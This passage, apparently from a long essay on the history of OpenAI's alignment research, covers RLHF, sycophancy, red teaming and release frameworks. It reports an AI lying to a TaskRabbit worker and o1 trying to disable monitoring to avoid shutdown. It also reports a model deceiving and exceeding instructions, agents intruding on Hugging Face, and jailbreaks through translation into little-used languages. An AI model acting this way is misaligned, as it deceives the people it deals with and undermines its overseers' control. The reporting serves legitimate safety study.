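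Later work found a similar rise and fall in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard and found that the reinforcement learning curve fitted well, though a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The exact formula therefore matters less than the rise and fall. The effect of data size also remained unsettled. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not find an explicit law for its effect.

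The biggest limitation is the gold model. The experiment measures the gap between a reward model and the labels it learned from, but there can also be a gap between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues said that their setup did not capture that second gap.

### The August 2022 plan

Leike, Schulman and Wu set out how this research was supposed to fit together in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). The plan had three pillars:

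1. Train AI systems using human feedback.
2. Train AI systems to assist human evaluation.
3. Train AI systems to do alignment research.

InstructGPT was the main example of human feedback in use. OpenAI wrote in the plan that this would not be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), because models might learn to give evaluators the answers they wanted to hear. The book summaries, WebGPT and the critiques were examples of using models to assist human evaluation. OpenAI had no results yet for the last pillar. It hoped to build a model that could do alignment research as well as people can, and then have humans spend more and more of their time reviewing the model's research instead of doing their own. OpenAI expected such a model to be easier to align than a system much smarter than people, because it would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields.

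Critics doubted that experiments on the models of 2022 could reveal the failures that matter most. A weak model cannot carry out a plan to deceive its overseers, so testing it will not reveal one. A much more capable model might behave well in tests because it recognises them as tests. The safeguards would then seem to work until they failed, and if the system were powerful enough, there might be no chance to try again. RLHF could even make things worse by training a model to hide its faults from the people who grade it.

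Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophe from AI, disagreed with the plan but strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish it. A colleague's write-up of their view, *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, summed up the plan as using "relatively unaligned AI to align AI" and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their own plans.

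OpenAI had already conceded part of the objection in its plan. It warned that most lessons from models like InstructGPT might not be directly useful if AI development went through a major discontinuity, and that the least capable model able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use. Gao and colleagues similarly conceded that their curves might break down once models were capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

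The reply rests on two claims. One is that AI will improve fairly continuously, so serious failures should appear first in milder forms that researchers can study. The other is that judging work is easier than doing it. Leike told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with an interview podcast, that this is true of many tasks, including alignment research, and that researchers now had an approach they could iterate on.

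OpenAI's experiments only modestly support the claim about judging. Labelers with AI help still missed most of the planted flaws in short summaries, and research is much harder to check than a summary.

The claim about continuity has held up better so far. Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that models trained heavily with reinforcement learning had worried him in early 2025 because several of them deceived people or cheated on tests. Over the following months, automated audits (in which one AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the result) found that newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google behaved better. He now thought that the move to automated alignment researchers "looks pretty continuous". *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that alignment was improving along with capability, but not by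 enough to match the higher stakes.

None of this resolves the critics' central worry, and Leike did not claim it did. He described the work up to then as alignment "on easy mode" because people could still read and understand what the models produced. Supervising models whose output people can no longer understand remained an unsolved problem, and his team had made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear right answers.

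### The flattering update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used every day in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. Three days later, the company began to withdraw the update because it had made GPT-4o sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses that term for a model that single-mindedly pursues human approval, for instance by flattering people or agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

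OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

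RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* treats the episode as over-optimisation, which is broadly right because OpenAI trained on a stand-in for what it wanted and optimised it too far. But the failure was probably different from the one Gao and colleagues had measured, in which reward models predicted the labeler's judgments wrongly. Here many users may really have liked the flattering answers, so a more accurate model of their clicks would have had the same fault. The 2022 experiment left out this gap between labels and what people really want.

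The experiment still held a practical lesson for OpenAI, because Gao and colleagues could see the answers getting worse only by keeping a separate measure that they did not use in training. OpenAI's formal launch tests included no such measure for sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, and OpenAI also tried the update on a small group of users, but that trial relied on thumbs-up ratings and stated preferences, much the same kind of approval that it had just added to the training.

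The only independent warning came from expert testers, some of whom said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the good numbers and released the update anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

By 2025 OpenAI understood the danger of sycophancy, but its release process did not account for it. The 2022 plan had predicted that models might tell people what they want to hear, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company was also researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but this work was not yet part of its pre-launch checks. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and would block a launch over problems of behaviour or personality even when user trials looked good.

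## ChatGPT and the dispute over whether safety research sped up AI

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot trained with RLHF, a method its safety researchers had been developing for five years. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. People who worried about AI risk began to argue over whether alignment research had sped up the technology they feared.

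### How InstructGPT and WebGPT led to ChatGPT

OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as "a sibling model to InstructGPT", trained with the same methods apart from slight differences in data collection. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and could consult replies suggested by a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue. As with InstructGPT, OpenAI then trained a reward model, using trainers' rankings of alternative versions of the chatbot's messages, and fine-tuned the chatbot against it with PPO. It repeated this process several times.

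This is documented use of the full method, which OpenAI had not claimed to use for the models it made the default in January 2022. The projects also shared staff. OpenAI's acknowledgements include Ouyang, Lowe, Almeida and Leike from InstructGPT, and Schulman and Hilton from WebGPT. Schulman led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT, according to Manke of UC Berkeley.

The idea of making ChatGPT conversational came partly from WebGPT. Schulman told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in May 2024 that people who ask questions always want to ask follow-up questions, and that a model sometimes needs to ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question. After the first version of WebGPT, his team decided to make the next one conversational. They built it on GPT-3.5, which finished training in early 2022. The new version could browse the web at first, but the team put less emphasis on browsing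 because GPT-3.5 had already learned so much in training. OpenAI did not mention WebGPT in the ChatGPT announcement, so the evidence for this link is Schulman's recollection and the staff the two projects shared.

Chat was a side project for part of that year. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI first fine-tuned it using methods from instruction following, its main reinforcement learning project. Schulman said the results excited everyone and people "forgot about chat for a little while". His team kept working on chat and eventually combined the instruction and chat data.

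Conversational data was the main new element in ChatGPT. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, published in MIT Technology Review, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the chatbot's makers. Liam Fedus, an OpenAI scientist, said the conversational data had a big positive effect. Schulman said that ChatGPT did not do much better than earlier models on standard benchmarks but was easier to use. Leike called it "more aligned with what humans want to do with it". Schulman later told Patel that a possible reason was that labelers had found it hard to judge what counted as completing a text helpfully, but had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should behave.

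In one example OpenAI published, a user asked about the time Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015. InstructGPT replied that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506 and described what he would think of the modern US.

OpenAI expected little from the launch. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy there, told Heaven that the team did not see ChatGPT as a new risk, because GPT-3.5 was already public. Staff and outside groups still tried to break the model before release. Willison (2023) quotes an account of a staff betting pool in which the highest guess for first-week users was 100,000. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, had not noticed the launch.

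### Habryka's charge and Christiano's defence

In early 2023 Christiano published a defence of his RLHF work at OpenAI, and Habryka challenged it. Habryka argued that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Earlier chatbots had been hard to sell because they said controversial things, and he thought RLHF removed this commercial bottleneck by giving developers much finer control over such output than imitation did. He guessed that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, and he credited RLHF with at least half of that.

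Christiano thought other differences mattered more. GPT-3.5 was a much better model than GPT-3, ChatGPT was designed to talk directly to users, and anyone could easily try it. The public had not kept up with progress since GPT-3 and was bound to notice it eventually. He believed that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

Schulman's 2024 interview gives each side some support. When Patel asked whether an outsider could have made ChatGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3.5, Schulman said that a single round of training on human-written examples would not have been enough. He said that several rounds, with people editing the model's answers each time, could have come "pretty close", with some difficulty. So OpenAI could probably have built a popular chatbot without reinforcement learning, but it would have taken more work.

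In February 2023 Habryka pointed to Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which had been hostile to users, as an example of what happens without RLHF. Christiano thought Microsoft had trained it badly, because it repeated itself more than older models also trained without RLHF. The case is weak evidence because the claim that Microsoft had not used RLHF was an outsider's guess.

Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about whether someone else would have done the RLHF work. Christiano said RLHF was always going to happen, and that Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who turned to language models after GPT-3, would have done it or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman was himself motivated by safety and might have been talked out of it. He wanted to see examples of RLHF teams at companies that Christiano and his colleagues had not influenced. He also saw a tension between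 the claim that RLHF was inevitable and the fact that people had justified working on it partly by saying it might not happen without them.

Christiano replied that developing RLHF early let researchers start sooner on the work that builds on it. More ambitious schemes such as debate also need a model to learn from expensive human judgments, and few people would work on RLHF's subtle failures before anyone had built it or seen it fail. He added that withholding useful methods might only delay progress temporarily and make it more abrupt later, when people discovered what their models could already do.

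The head start was valuable only if researchers could use it. Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up work had not gone well on GPT-3 and seemed to start working only on later models. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results on models about a hundred times smaller than the ones they turned out to need. He therefore found the most compelling argument against his work to be that safety researchers could have left RLHF to others and spent the time on approaches better suited to small models. OpenAI's researchers did get something from the early start, as the book summaries and critiques of 2021 and 2022 show, but much less than Christiano had hoped.

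### Days or months?

The two men were closer on the size of the effect than they first appeared. Christiano initially called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but Habryka was counting it against nearly all AI spending in 2023, including spending inside large companies, and he put that total at $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano was then willing to accept that ChatGPT had added 2–5%. He estimated that the whole release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected more of the new money to go directly into building AGI and worried about a race between companies. He was less concerned about the lost weeks than about new companies entering the field that were less careful than the existing labs.

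Christiano also gave a much smaller estimate, "a few days", for how much his own work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI, though he called it a wild guess. It is not comparable to Habryka's figure for ChatGPT, because ChatGPT depended on many other people and on OpenAI's decision to release it. None of the estimates is based on measurement. They do suggest that even a critic thought the launch had sped up AI by months rather than years, and only part of that is due to alignment research.

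Habryka was harsher about WebGPT, which he considered among the work that had most shortened the time to powerful AI. He feared that training models to act on the internet would make AI much more profitable, harder to align and dangerous sooner. Christiano replied that nearly all the acceleration came from products that earned money and attention, or from building larger models. He also thought that RLHF would be less likely to produce deceptive AI than scaling up pure text predictors until they could transform the world, because the predictors would need to be much more intelligent to do that.

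Another participant pointed out that Facebook's AI researchers had published a language model with search six months before WebGPT. But their system only wrote a query and received documents, while WebGPT could run new searches and follow links. WebGPT's part in ChatGPT's success had little to do with the web, since Schulman's team had de-emphasized browsing. Habryka worried more about later systems that act online.

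### Two rival assistants

Anthropic and DeepMind both built assistants with RLHF before ChatGPT came out, which offers some test of whether the method was inevitable.

Anthropic's paper came first, in April 2022. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had contractors hold open-ended conversations with models of up to 52 billion parameters. The contractors saw two replies at each turn. Some chose the more helpful one, while others tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful one, so that the model could learn what to avoid. Anthropic retrained the models about once a week on the contractors' latest choices.

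RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores on some academic tests, a loss known as an alignment tax, and did the same to Anthropic's small models. But Anthropic's models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on most tests when given no examples, and RLHF also made models trained on code better at programming. Bai and colleagues called this an "alignment bonus" and saw little reason to deploy a model without such training. These results support Habryka's view that RLHF was commercially useful.

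The paper is weak evidence that RLHF would have happened anyway, though. Dario Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Amanda Askell, all formerly of OpenAI, helped write it, and Christiano, Hilton, Leike and Wu commented on a draft. Habryka had already excluded Anthropic for this reason.

DeepMind followed in September 2022 with Sparrow, a chatbot that could cite results from Google searches. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) lists 23 rules for it, such as not making threats or claiming to have feelings. Raters chose the best of several replies, and in separate conversations tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule. DeepMind trained one set of reward models on the raters' preferences and another to detect violations. Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of the conversations in which raters tried to make it do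 so.

Glaese and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with supervised training, the main point on which Christiano and Habryka disagreed. The model that did best on preferences and rule-following combined used reinforcement learning with best-of-eight sampling. On factual questions, raters judged 78% of the answers it gave with evidence to be plausible and supported, compared with 76% for a supervised model with the same sampling, a difference within the margin of error. But the supervised model needed the reward models to choose its answers, and without them it scored 57%. The Sparrow results show that human preferences were valuable, and that developers can get some of that value without reinforcement learning.

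Like Anthropic's assistant, Sparrow had a link to OpenAI, where its last listed author, Geoffrey Irving, had worked. DeepMind itself had worked on the method since its 2017 project with Christiano.

Google's chatbot LaMDA is a more independent comparison. According to Bai and colleagues, Google trained it through supervised learning on human ratings, without reinforcement learning. Schulman remembered LaMDA as good at chat but built more for fun, such as playing a character, than for practical help. Companies would clearly have built chatbots without OpenAI's alignment team, but LaMDA does not show whether they would soon have made one as useful as ChatGPT.

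By late 2022, at least three companies could train an assistant with RLHF, but only OpenAI had offered one free to the general public. If OpenAI's alignment team had stopped work that year, other companies would still have had the method. It is much less clear what would have happened if nobody had developed RLHF from 2017 onwards, because the people behind all three assistants had worked together or learned from one another. Christiano is probably right that someone would have found RLHF or a substitute, but these projects cannot show how much later that would have been.

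### What RLHF leaves unfixed

Christiano himself warned against treating progress on RLHF as progress on alignment. The case for accepting some acceleration depends partly on how much RLHF fixes. RLHF made models far better at following requests and taught ChatGPT to refuse many harmful ones. Yet Agarwal told Heaven that it was still "quite easy" to write prompts that got around the refusals.

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Casper, Davies and colleagues divided RLHF's problems into those that better practice could solve and fundamental ones, which can't be fully solved without something other than RLHF. The first group includes careless labelers, while the second includes the difficulty of judging hard tasks and the risk that a model learns to mislead its judges. They acknowledge that the line between the groups is not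 sharp.

Comparisons also lose information. In an example from Casper and colleagues, option A is always worth 1. Option B is worth 10, but evaluators recognise this only 40% of the time and otherwise value it at 0. They therefore value B at 4 on average, yet prefer A 60% of the time. A reward model fitted to those choices in the usual way would score A about 0.4 points higher, so training would favour the worse option.

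A reward model can also learn the wrong lesson from sound judgments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that current methods often learn features that correlate with human approval rather than those that cause it. ChatGPT's verbosity may be an example. OpenAI attributed it to trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more thorough, and to over-optimisation, for which it cited Gao and colleagues. OpenAI's researchers had measured over-optimisation only weeks before the launch, but ChatGPT still had the problem.

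A judge who sees one answer at a time can't detect some faults. Sparrow's rules banned stereotypes, but reinforcement learning made its biases slightly worse on two sets of test questions. On one, a bias score that runs from −1 to 1, with 0 as neutral, rose from 0.06 to 0.10. Bai and colleagues feared that their training might align models only "on the surface". They also noted that people stop penalising a model's errors once they become subtle enough.

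The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed that RLHF could still go wrong after years of practice. Leike reported better audit results in January 2026, but they do not isolate the effect of RLHF. Casper and colleagues recommended combining RLHF with other safeguards that fail in different ways. They warned that such safeguards may be hard to find, because other AI training methods share many of RLHF's weaknesses.

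## Testing GPT-4 before release and publishing the findings, 2022 to 2024

Besides RLHF, OpenAI relied on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully so that the developer can fix the faults before release. From 2022 it published the testers' findings in system cards.

### A first attempt, with pictures

OpenAI had started selling GPT-3 without waiting for this kind of testing. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI, the company knew about GPT-3's biases but offered it to vetted developers while outside scholars were probing it. Agarwal, the policy researcher, told the article's writer that the sales and the outside research had so far happened in parallel, and "maybe that should change for future models".

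In February 2022 OpenAI invited about two dozen outside researchers to attack DALL·E 2, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. In April it opened a preview to a limited number of trusted users and published a system card. Users could get around the filters by describing a banned subject indirectly, such as by asking for a pool of red liquid instead of blood. The model tended to draw lawyers as white men and flight attendants as women. One of OpenAI's safeguards had added to the bias, because filtering sexual images out of the training data had also removed many ordinary pictures of women.

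Some testers wanted OpenAI to release the model without the ability to draw faces, according to a Wired article from May 2022. OpenAI kept that ability and at first asked users not to share realistic faces.

OpenAI then gave people access to DALL·E 2 gradually. According to its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), early users had made over 3 million images by 18 May. OpenAI had adjusted its text filters and was ready to admit up to 1,000 people a week from the waiting list. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a later fix for prompts that don't specify race or gender, such as "firefighter". In the company's evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. The beta version opened in July.

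### The experts who tested GPT-4

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. In between, more than 50 outside experts tested it, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Their fields included cybersecurity, biological risk, international security and the long-term risks of AI. The system card, published with the report, also lists chemistry, nuclear risk, disinformation, law, education and healthcare. Lama Ahmad ran the testing programme, and Agarwal and Gretchen Krueger led work on the system card.

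The experts mostly explored the model freely, looking for problems in the areas they knew. They tested early versions first, then versions with some of the safeguards in place. One tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the chemical literature, planning a synthesis and checking what suppliers had in stock. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the system found a similar compound that anyone could buy. The worry was that someone could use the same steps to find a substitute for a dangerous chemical whose sale suppliers control.

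Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and acquire resources without human help. Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher, led this work. Her team put the model in a simple loop in which it could write out its reasoning, run code and hand tasks to copies of itself. The tasks included:

- writing a phishing attack against a particular person
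- setting up an open-source language model on a new server
- hiding its traces on the server it was using
- hiring a person online for a small job

In the best-known test, GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. A TaskRabbit worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 generated reasoning that it should not reveal that it was one, then replied that it had a vision impairment. The episode is evidence that GPT-4 could come up with a useful lie, but weak evidence that it could have done the whole task alone, because a researcher was carrying out its actions in the browser.

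ARC found that the versions it tested were not effective at replicating on their own. But OpenAI did not let ARC fine-tune the model, which might have revealed more ability, and ARC never tested the final version. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that the final version could handle longer texts and solve problems better than the versions ARC tested, and that both improvements might matter for replication.

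ARC's involvement also makes it harder to judge what OpenAI lost in the 2020–2021 departures, because Christiano and Barnes still had some influence on GPT-4's safety testing from outside. However, OpenAI decided which versions they saw and when.

### What changed before launch

OpenAI used the experts' recommendations and data to train the model further. An early version of GPT-4 gave an expert the steps for making a dangerous chemical from simple ingredients. OpenAI collected more training data on such requests, and the launch version refused. When asked how to make a bomb, the early model gave a general outline, while the later one refused.

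Some corrections made the model less likely to refuse. When asked where to find cheap cigarettes, the early model refused, treating the question as a request for something illegal or harmful. The later one warned about smoking and then suggested places to look. To train the model both to refuse harmful requests and to answer acceptable ones, OpenAI added a reward from GPT-4 classifiers that checked answers against written rules. It developed this method further in 2024.

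According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, these changes made GPT-4 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. GPT-4 also followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often on sensitive subjects such as medical advice and self-harm. On a standard set of prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, GPT-4 produced it 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

These are large improvements, but an 82% reduction still leaves about one bad answer for every five or six there were before. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the red team, from RLHF, or from a more capable underlying model.

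RLHF doesn't seem to have reduced GPT-4's ability much. On multiple-choice exam questions, the model did equally well on average before and after the training. But its calibration got worse. Before RLHF, answers to which it gave an 80% probability were right about 80% of the time. Afterwards, its confidence was a much poorer guide to whether it was correct.

OpenAI clearly documented its use of both RLHF and red teaming on GPT-4. The staff credits list Ouyang, Wu, Almeida, Leike and Lowe under "Foundational RLHF and InstructGPT work". Leike and Lowe were also the alignment leads for GPT-4, and Schulman led the reinforcement learning and alignment work overall. The red-teaming programme relied on different people, mostly from the policy side of the company.

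OpenAI was much less open about how it had built GPT-4. It withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. This left outsiders with little information for investigating the causes of the faults OpenAI had reported.

### What a red team can miss

A red team can prove that a fault exists by producing it once, but it can't prove that a model has no faults. Suppose a model misbehaves on a fraction p of a certain kind of request, and testers try n such requests at random. The chance that they see no failure is:

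(1 − p)^n

A model that fails once in every 1,000 requests will pass 3,000 tests in a row about 5% of the time. Passing 3,000 tests is therefore good evidence only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. If each of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million monthly users had sent one such request, a model with that failure rate would have failed about 100,000 times.

Real attackers are harder to plan for because they look for what testers missed. OpenAI acknowledged at launch that jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, still worked on GPT-4. It also said in the system card that it had built and tested its safeguards mainly in English, and that its testers tended to have ties to Western, English-speaking countries. In October 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University reported that they got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time by translating harmful requests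 into little-used languages such as Zulu, compared with less than 1% in English.

A red team also cannot decide what the developer does with its findings. OpenAI asked expert forecasters how the launch of GPT-4 might speed up the race to build AI, a worry Habryka had also raised about ChatGPT. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly would reduce the effect. OpenAI published this prediction in the system card on the day it launched GPT-4.

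### Thresholds for release

OpenAI kept publishing system cards after GPT-4. The *DALL·E 3 System Card*, from October 2023, describes how ChatGPT's refusals and separate classifiers screened image requests. But the early cards did not say in advance what test result would stop a launch.

OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 to fill that gap. It covered four categories of catastrophic risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself or improve AI. In each category, OpenAI would rate a model low, medium, high or critical, once before adding safeguards and once after. The highest rating in any category became the model's overall rating.

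OpenAI could release a model only if its overall rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing one only if that rating was high or lower. For biological weapons, for instance, a medium rating meant that the model gave useful extra help to experts trying to create a known threat. A high rating meant that it could help someone with only basic training create a known threat, or enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat.

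A new Preparedness team (later disbanded) ran the evaluations, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed them and made recommendations. OpenAI's leadership made the decision, which the board could overturn.

The cards for GPT-4o and o1, both from 2024, gave these ratings:

| Category | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Low |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Low | Medium |
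| Persuasion | Medium | Medium |
| Model autonomy | Low | Low |

GPT-4o could produce speech as well as text. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes work by more than 100 outside testers who together spoke 45 languages, whereas GPT-4's testers were mostly Western. In rare cases during testing, the model imitated the user's voice. OpenAI then limited it to a few preset voices and added a classifier that stopped the conversation if the voice changed. The medium rating for persuasion came from written text. GPT-4o's articles and chatbot conversations were not more persuasive than human writing overall, but they were in three of 12 comparisons.

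OpenAI's o1, released as a preview in September 2024, was its first reasoning model, trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It received a medium rating for biological threats because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known one. Apollo Research, an outside group that studies deception by AI, gave o1 a goal and let it discover that its developers were monitoring it and planned to shut it down for pursuing that goal. The model tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of cases. Apollo thought a catastrophe was unlikely because o1 was not yet good enough at acting on its own. OpenAI published this result, but its framework had no separate category for such behaviour, since it rated what a model could do rather than what it was inclined to do.

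The framework improved on deciding case by case, since it gave outsiders a written standard they could use to criticise the company. But OpenAI still wrote the standard, rated its own models against it and could change it. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the tracked categories and allowed the release of models with high capability if the safeguards were good enough. It also said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection.

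Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had raised a related concern the month before about an OpenAI post on "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing systems and learning from their use. He thought the post tipped the company towards releasing a model unless there was overwhelming evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

### Pressure from launch dates

The best-supported case of a product team bypassing safety review involves Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and partner. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 that some OpenAI staff believed contained GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did this without approval from the companies' joint safety board.

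Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, its spokesman Frank Shaw confirmed that Bing had run small tests that included results from an early version of the model. He also confirmed that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, and said it approved them later. The tests exposed members of the public to an early GPT-4 months before its release.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressed to rush the framework's tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. The company had sent out invitations to a launch party before testing began, and it ran the evaluations within a single week. One employee said that OpenAI had "basically failed" at the process.

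An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the Preparedness team said that staff had completed the tests on a tight schedule and were rethinking how to do them. OpenAI held back the new voice features for further testing. The system card came out in August, nearly three months after the release of the model's text version.

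The two accounts mostly agree on the facts. OpenAI ran the tests, and the ratings it published allowed a release. But it had set the release date before it had the results, which made a bad result much harder to act on.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testing times had become even shorter. Testers had about six months with GPT-4, but some had only days with newer models. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI responded that automated tests had made its work more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. That may be true for known risks, which a computer can check quickly, but it is less convincing for risks that nobody has yet thought to test. For example, the GPT-4o update released that month had passed the automated tests even though it flattered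 users.

### A cancelled launch and a resignation

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a major release, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its test results. The model was due in October as an improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly at working without human help. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on 28 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

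Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had scored poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to complete a task. The 2023 framework had not rated these tendencies.

This is good evidence that by 2026 safety tests could override a commercial plan. OpenAI could probably afford to cancel, since it had other new models on sale. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195*.

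Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The same objection applies to every system card since DALL·E 2, because outside experts could advise but only OpenAI could stop a launch.

Days later, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI's safety team and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic. Robinson had led the team's transparency work and says he led the writing of the safety reports for the company's major launches, 12 in all. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿, in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), adds that he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, so he joined around the time of GPT-4's release.

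Robinson criticized iterative deployment, which he described as trial and error. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as systems became more capable. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but thought that a company rushing from one launch to the next could not take enough care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) says he did not think new rules and laws would be enough. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants and busy airports, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

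Some readers were sceptical, and one commenter quoted by 爱范儿 wanted anyone who publicly leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how much of its stock they own and have sold. The request is reasonable, but it doesn't address the argument, and few people knew OpenAI's release process as well as Robinson did.

Robinson's main example also points to a gap in that process. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during testing, before any launch decision. System cards and release thresholds control when a model reaches customers, but a model that can act on the internet can do harm while its developer is still evaluating it. OpenAI partly addressed this in its reply to Robinson. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, improving its live monitoring of models and working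 more with outside testers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

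## Rewarding each step of reasoning, from school mathematics to o1

While some people at OpenAI tested finished models for harmful behaviour, others worked on how a model reasons before it answers. They started with school mathematics, where people can find mistakes and a program can check the final answer.

### Picking the best of a hundred solutions

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. The researchers released it because GPT-3 kept failing at problems a bright middle-school student could solve. An early mistake usually ruined the rest of the solution, since the model had no way to go back and correct it. From their first results, the researchers estimated that solving 80% of the problems with fine-tuning alone would require a model with 10^16 parameters,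 over 50,000 times as many as GPT-3.

They instead trained a separate reward model, called a verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, a program marked each one right or wrong by its final answer, and the verifier learned from those marks. On a new problem, GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked the one it scored highest. With a verifier, a model with 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion that answered once, a gain about the same as making the model 30 times larger.

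The smaller model also did much better when it wrote out its steps. Without a verifier, it solved 20.6% of the problems this way and 5.2% when it gave only an answer.

Choosing from more than about 400 solutions made the results worse. The researchers suspected that such a wide search found wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly, the same kind of over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured a year later.

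### Right answers for wrong reasons

Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged a flaw in their marking, which is that faulty reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer. Suppose the problem is to simplify 16/64, and a model writes:

1. Both numbers contain a 6, so cancel the sixes.
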